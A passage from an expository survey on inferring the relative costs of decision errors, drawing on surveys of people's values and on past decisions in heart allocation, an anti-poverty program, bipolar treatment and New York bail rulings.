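| Patients who get a heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
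| Miles traveled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The new policy achieves 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current rules. But the policy that only maximizes life-years reaches 92 percent without surveying anyone, so it achieves about nine-tenths of the new policy's improvement over the current rules.

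The survey matters more for the choice between the two new policies. Compared with maximizing life-years alone, the survey-based policy gives up about 0.1 years of life per heart, but it raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for patients who are hard to match. People who care only about life-years would reject that trade, and most others would probably accept it. The weights matter much less when the survey-based policy is compared with the current rules, because it is better on everything except distance.

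The size of the gain in life-years is uncertain because the simulator relies on predictions from past records. If the same predictions both choose the patients and score the policy, the score will probably be too high. Hidden confounding could also distort the predictions, for instance if doctors declined hearts for patients who were frailer than their records showed. More accurate answers about people's values wouldn't fix either problem.

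### Combining answers that disagree

Patients deciding about their own surgery can use their own cost ratio, but a bail rule or a heart allocation policy applies to everyone, so someone must combine people's answers. Stevenson and Mayson use the median, Zilberstein and colleagues average people's weights, and Hiranandani reports each person's weights separately. The choice of method can change the policy, as Hiranandani's results from ten participants illustrate.

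| How to combine the ten answers | Missed cancer : false alarm | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a false alarm counted as equally bad for everyone | 10.6 | 9% |
| Median ratio | 6.5 | 13% |
| Average, with each person's two weights adding up to 1 | 5.5 | 15% |
| Average, with a missed cancer counted as equally bad for everyone | 4.9 | 17% |

The averages differ because each person's answers reveal only a ratio. Someone with a ratio of 31 might dread cancer more than other people or mind false alarms less, and their answers don't distinguish between the two. The first row assumes that everyone minds false alarms equally, so the two people with a ratio of 31 must dread cancer intensely, and they pull the average up. The last row assumes that everyone dreads cancer equally, so those two must not mind false alarms much, and they affect the average less.

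Zilberstein and colleagues scale each person's weights to the same length before averaging them. The resulting policy maximizes the participants' average utility only if this scaling makes their utilities comparable. The scaling gives everyone a similar say, which is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels.

Averaging can also produce a policy that suits few of the people who answered. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, this means that a few participants gave these patients a lot of weight and most gave them little. A policy based on the average gives them more weight than most participants did and less than the others did. Zilberstein and colleagues note that other ways of combining answers could put more emphasis on fairness between participants.

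People may answer differently if they know a survey will set policy. If a hospital averages cost ratios, one person who claims that a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm can outweigh dozens of others. If it uses the median, that person has no more influence than anyone else with an above-median ratio. This is a good reason to use medians for single-number answers, although a median ignores how far answers are from it. Asking participants to compare whole sets of results makes exaggeration harder, but they can still pretend to care about only one outcome.

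No method of combining answers can correct for asking the wrong people. *Choosing Freedom* suggests that people who have experienced a harm may deserve particular attention, but a survey of former detainees and one of crime victims could lead to different bail rules. It also raises the question of whether policymakers should take differences between demographic groups into account. If women find jail worse than men do, as Bambauer and Roth's results suggest for prison, a county could require a higher risk before detaining a woman. It could instead use one threshold for everyone, but detention would then do more harm to women on average.

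## Inferring the costs of errors from past decisions

Surveys measure what people say they would accept, but Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, point out that people may judge comparisons between errors poorly in the abstract. They instead study how to observe someone's decisions and infer which costs would make those decisions the best ones. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices already have the records this requires. The difficulty is telling whether a strange decision comes from unusual values or from a mistake.

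### From a threshold to a cost ratio

Suppose an emergency doctor treats patients for a heart attack whenever their risk of having one is 20 percent or more. Of 100 patients at exactly that risk, 20 are having a heart attack and 80 are not. Treating them all means 80 needless treatments, and treating none means 20 missed cases. If the doctor is indifferent between the two, a missed case must be 80/20 = 4 times as bad as a needless treatment. In general, a threshold $t$ implies a cost ratio of

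$$r = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

This method uses the earlier threshold formula in reverse, inferring the ratio of error costs from the risk at which doctors start treatment. Like a survey answer, the inferred ratio reflects both a doctor's values and their beliefs about the facts. A doctor who thinks the treatment rarely helps will wait for a higher risk before treating, and so will appear less concerned about missed cases.

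An analyst can't directly see the risk threshold above which a doctor treats patients, but can estimate each patient's risk and look for the point where the decisions change. If the riskiest untreated patient had a 19 percent risk and the least risky treated patient had a 22 percent risk, the doctor acted as if failing to treat a patient who needed it were between 3.5 and 4.3 times as bad as treating one who didn't.

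### Why close calls are informative

This approach is known as inverse decision theory. Laidlaw and Russell write the cost of a false positive as $c$ and the cost of a false negative as $1-c$, and call $c$ the loss parameter. On this scale, $c$ is also the decision threshold, so the doctor in the example has a $c$ of 0.2.

We can learn little about $c$ from easy decisions. Nobody would quarantine a traveler whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, however much they feared the disease. People might disagree about a traveler with some symptoms and no test result, and their decisions would show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement. If all of a doctor's patients had a risk of either 1 or 99 percent, and the doctor treated only those at 99 percent, the cost ratio could be anything from 1/99 to 99.

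Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions an analyst needs to see. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases are near the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, $p_c$ is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method could do better by more than a constant factor.

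Around a threshold of 20 percent, an error of two percentage points is small, since the implied cost ratio stays between 3.5 and 4.6. Near zero, the same error spans very different ratios, as it did in Hiranandani's cancer study. Cost estimates from past decisions are therefore least precise for the errors that people most want to avoid.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the true risk in each case, but in practice the analyst gets the risk from a model. If the model estimates a 20 percent risk for patients whose actual risk is 30 percent, the analyst will infer a ratio of 4 instead of the 2.3 implied by the doctor's decisions.

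### Decision makers who ignore information

Suppose a busy doctor looks at blood pressure and heart rate but ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The first two measurements divide patients into two groups, and half of each group has an abnormal ECG.

| Group | Risk with normal ECG | Risk with abnormal ECG | Average risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
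| A | 5% | 45% | 25% | Treat everyone |
| B | 2% | 28% | 15% | Treat no one |

According to the full chart, this doctor treats some patients with a 5 percent risk and leaves others with a 28 percent risk untreated, and no cost ratio makes both decisions right. An analyst who knows that the doctor ignores the ECG can use the average risks instead, which put the threshold between 15 and 25 percent and the ratio between 3 and 5.7. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, under a mild condition, the formula for the number of decisions still holds in this case if the risks are calculated from the information the doctor used.

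If the analyst doesn't know what information the doctor ignores, the analyst has to infer that from the decisions as well. The number of decisions needed then grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The proof also needs a smoothness condition. Roughly, a small change in the costs must not cause a sudden change in how closely a doctor using one set of information could imitate a doctor using another. In some cases that violate this condition, even unlimited data would not identify the costs. Knowing only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible is also not enough, because the same decisions could be close to the best possible under several different costs.

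Knowing the costs a doctor assigns to errors can be more useful than copying the doctor's decisions. With a cost ratio of 4 and the full chart, a policy would treat only the patients with risks of 28 and 45 percent, which follows the doctor's own values more closely than the doctor's decisions do.

### Whom an anti-poverty program favored

Inferring welfare weights is harder, since a family may rank first because it would gain more or because officials care more about it. Suppose a program ranks family A above family B. If A would gain 100 pesos and B would gain 150, a peso to A must count at least 1.5 times as much as a peso to B. If A would instead gain 300 pesos, the same ranking implies only that a peso to A counts at least half as much as a peso to B.

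*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start the program early, so researchers can estimate the effects of the payments. On average, the payments raised consumption by about 16 percent and reduced sick days among young children, but hardly affected school attendance.

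The method assumes that the value of paying household $i$ is

$$w(x_i)\Bigl(\sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta_{ij} + \alpha\Bigr)$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the predicted effect on outcome $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight on that outcome, $\alpha$ is the value of paying the household regardless of the measured effects, and $w(x_i)$ is the household's welfare weight. Björkegren and colleagues first predicted the effects from the trial. They then found the weights that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households with children most likely, allowing for some random error.

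Separating the welfare weights from the other terms required assuming that some details of a household's makeup, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, change how much the household gains but not how much officials care about it. Without such an assumption, welfare weights alone could explain the whole ranking, as if officials were indifferent to what the money achieved.

The table shows their estimates as multipliers, where 1 means a characteristic makes no difference. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of just over 400 Mexican residents.

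| Characteristic | Priority in original ranking | Implied weight, original score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households had much higher priority in the ranking, but they also gained much more from the money. Once the researchers accounted for these larger gains, the original score implied a slightly lower weight on Indigenous households than on others, or a relative weight just below 1. That result is fragile, because the relative weight was above 1 when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only eligibility instead of the full ranking. The finding that larger gains explain much of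 the priority is more robust.

About 55 percent of the implied value came from paying households at all, and about 45 percent came from higher consumption. Less than 1 percent came from health and schooling, though official documents emphasized both. This is partly because the program had so little effect on attendance. The weights on health and schooling are also imprecise. Because households choose how to spend the money, a positive weight on consumption in this model means that consumption counts for more in the ranking than it does for the households themselves.

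Björkegren and colleagues propose using the method for a "value audit," in which officials compare the weights a program implies with their stated aims or with what residents want. They describe the original weights as similar to the residents' answers. That seems to overstate the similarity for education, where the score cut a household's weight by about half but residents would have cut it by 6 percent. Residents also wanted more weight on children's health.

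Officials can run the audit on a proposed score before adopting it, or start from a set of weights and see which households would come first. If they cared only about schooling, they would give priority to richer households, a policy few anti-poverty programs would want to state publicly. Using the residents' weights would raise average consumption by about 1 percent and reduce missed school days by about 4 percent, so here a large change in the weights changes the average results only modestly.

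### Doctors' choices in bipolar disorder

Patients may also differ in which outcomes matter most to them. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania. Antidepressants can relieve the first but may trigger the second. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, try to infer the right balance from doctors' prescriptions. They assume that each patient's utility is

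$$u = \omega\,Y + (1-\omega)\,Z$$

where $Y$ and $Z$ are scores for the two outcomes, with higher values being better, and that doctors try to maximize it but sometimes choose wrongly.

Suppose an antidepressant would have the following effects on three patients.

| Patient | Improvement in depression | Worsening of mania | Treatment is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | ω is above 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | ω is above 0.5 |
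| 3 | 1 | 3 | ω is above 0.75 |

If doctors treat the first two patients but not the third, $\omega$ is between 0.5 and 0.75. With real data, the analyst estimates the effects from the records, works out the best treatment for each patient at many values of $\omega$, and compares these treatments with the ones doctors chose. In a fuller version, both $\omega$ and the chance that the doctor chooses well can vary with the patient's characteristics.

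The method works better the more often doctors choose the best treatment. In simulations with 100 patients and a true $\omega$ of 0.25, the estimates averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05, when doctors chose the best treatment 80 percent of the time. When they chose it 60 percent of the time, the average was 0.34 and the standard deviation was 0.24, so a single estimate would be almost useless. Increasing the number of patients to 500 brought the average back to 0.25 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.08.

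Luckett and colleagues prove that the utility can be identified from the records if doctors have more than a 50 percent chance of choosing the best treatment for every patient. But when they applied the method to the observational part of STEP-BD, a large US study of bipolar disorder, they estimated that doctors chose the best treatment for only 43 to 45 percent of patients. In the simplest version of the model, the weight on depression was 0.04, and doctors' choices matched the resulting recommendations 43 percent of the time.

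That estimate is a poor guide to what doctors or patients wanted. In this version, the fitting procedure picks the weight whose rate of agreement with doctors' decisions is farthest from 50 percent in either direction. It would choose a weight that agreed with 43 percent of decisions over one that agreed with 56 percent, so it may select the utility that fits the decisions worst.

A second analysis balanced depression against side effects such as headaches and poor memory. From the same patients, drugs and prescriptions, the researchers estimated a weight on depression of 0.60 when they assumed that doctors were equally likely to choose well for every patient, and 0.10 when they let that chance vary. Changing the assumption about doctors' skill therefore changed the apparent goal of treatment from mostly relieving depression to mostly avoiding side effects.

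Luckett and colleagues report that all their learned policies would improve on standard care for both outcomes in each analysis. One reason may be that part of the decision required no trade-off between the outcomes. Patients with a history of substance abuse seemed to have worse depression and mania on antidepressants, while other patients had less depression and no more mania. Nearly any $\omega$ therefore leads to the same recommendation for each group as a whole, so $\omega$ can't be inferred from decisions of this kind.

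### Identical decisions from different beliefs

Imagine a second emergency doctor who overestimates risk, so that a 20 percent risk seems like 40 percent. This doctor considers a missed case 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment, and so treats only patients whose risk seems to be at least 40 percent. The first doctor judged risk accurately and considered a missed case 4 times as bad as a needless treatment. The two doctors treat exactly the same patients, so their records would be identical no matter how many years of data an analyst had.

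The Mexican ranking has the same ambiguity. Officials designed the poverty score to identify poor households, before the trial could show who gained most. Their ranking favored indigenous households by a factor of 1.83 if they expected every household to gain equally, but it slightly favored other households if they knew the real effects. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the implied weights can differ from what officials wanted if officials had different beliefs about the effects.

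*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows when an analyst can tell that someone is making mistakes without knowing the costs of those mistakes. Its main example is a judge who detains defendants if they seem too likely to miss a court date. Suppose a judge's records show the following for defendants of the same race and age.

| Criminal record | Missed court, among those released | Would have missed court, among those detained |
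|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 20% at most |
| Long | 35% | 70% at most |

Releasing people with long records who miss court 35 percent of the time is justified only if the judge's threshold is at least 35 percent, but detaining people with short records is justified only if it is 20 percent or lower. No cost ratio fits both decisions, even if the judge learned things in the courtroom that the records leave out. The judge could detain the same number of people and have fewer missed court dates by detaining some of the people with long records in place of some with short records.

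In general, let $x_0$ be the characteristics that may affect how bad the judge considers each error, and $x_1$ the ones that may affect only the predicted risk. Write $\mu_1$ for the rate of missed court dates among those released and $\bar\mu_0$ for the highest possible rate among those detained. An accurate judge's decisions must satisfy

$$\max_{x_1}\,\mu_1(x_0,x_1) \;\le\; \min_{x_1}\,\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1)$$

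for every $x_0$. If they do, the threshold can be anywhere between the two sides. For example, if the left side is 15 percent and the right side is 40, a missed court date could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.7 times as bad as a needless detention.

Nobody sees what detained defendants would have done, so $\bar\mu_0$ has to be inferred from other evidence. In New York City, cases are assigned to judges almost at random within a court session. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 9 miss court, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 18 miss court. Even if all 10 people the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the total would be 28, so at most 28 − 9 = 19 of the strict judge's 40 detainees (48 percent) would have missed court.

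### Mistakes by New York judges

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 in all. After correcting for multiple testing, they find that at least 5 of the 25 made decisions that no error costs could justify if those costs depended only on the defendant's race and age. If the costs could instead depend on race and whether the charge was a felony, the number was 8.

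These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The clearest errors all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in the middle three fifths, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate predictions.

The result depends on what the analyst assumes a judge may care about. Almost any pattern of decisions can be explained if every recorded characteristic can affect the costs of errors, because each kind of defendant can then have a different threshold, or if the analyst knows nothing about the people in jail, because the judge might have had perfect information about them. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted a missed court date or a new arrest as the same kind of failure, at least 64 percent of the judges failed the test. When they let judges weigh missed court dates, nonviolent crimes and violent crimes separately, the figure was 20 percent.

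Failing the test is therefore evidence of either a mistake or a preference the analyst ruled out. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of a defendant's family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but the data don't record. If those circumstances made defendants more likely to miss court and judges more reluctant to detain them, an analyst could mistake the judges' compassion for a prediction error.

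Passing the test doesn't show that a judge is accurate, either. A judge who exaggerates every defendant's risk but still ranks defendants correctly will always pass, like the second emergency doctor. The test can detect a wrong ranking but not a misplaced threshold, and the cost ratio depends on the threshold's position.

Correcting the mistakes still requires a cost ratio. Rambachan estimates that a statistical rule would do at least as well as the error-prone judges if it replaced them only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. If it replaced them for all defendants, whether it did better or worse than the judges would depend on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date.

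### Carrying old practice forward

An analyst who builds inferred costs into a new policy adopts past decision makers' judgments about what matters. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of the release decisions, after accounting for differences in the risk of misconduct. Suppose judges detain Black defendants from a 20 percent risk and white defendants from 30 percent. An analyst who infers costs separately for each group will conclude that a mistaken release is 4 times as costly as a mistaken detention for Black defendants, but only 2.3 times as costly for white defendants. This comparison is useful as a test for unfair treatment, as Laidlaw and Russell suggest, but a policy that adopted both ratios would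 apply the lower threshold to Black defendants more consistently than the judges did.

A single ratio for everyone would remove the double standard but would still come from the same decisions. It could also turn a factual error into a value judgment. If judges detained too many people because they overestimated the risk, the analyst would conclude that the judges considered missed court dates very bad. A new policy that used the inferred ratio would keep detaining too many people even if it predicted risk accurately.

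Past decisions also reflect conditions that may have changed. A hospital with few free beds might admit only patients with at least a 40 percent risk, which implies a ratio of 1.5. If it opens a new ward and keeps that ratio, it will still turn away patients its doctors always wanted to admit. The decision maker's interests may differ from those of the people affected. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed heart attack may treat at a 2 percent risk, although patients who understood the side effects would prefer to wait.

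A hospital can guard against some of this by showing doctors the ratio their decisions imply and asking whether they would defend it. Doctors who treat every patient with a risk of at least 2 percent may not realize that, at that threshold, they are accepting 49 needless treatments for each case they catch. If they say that 9 would be reasonable, the hospital should find out whether they misjudged the risk, feared being sued or had a good reason that isn't in the records.
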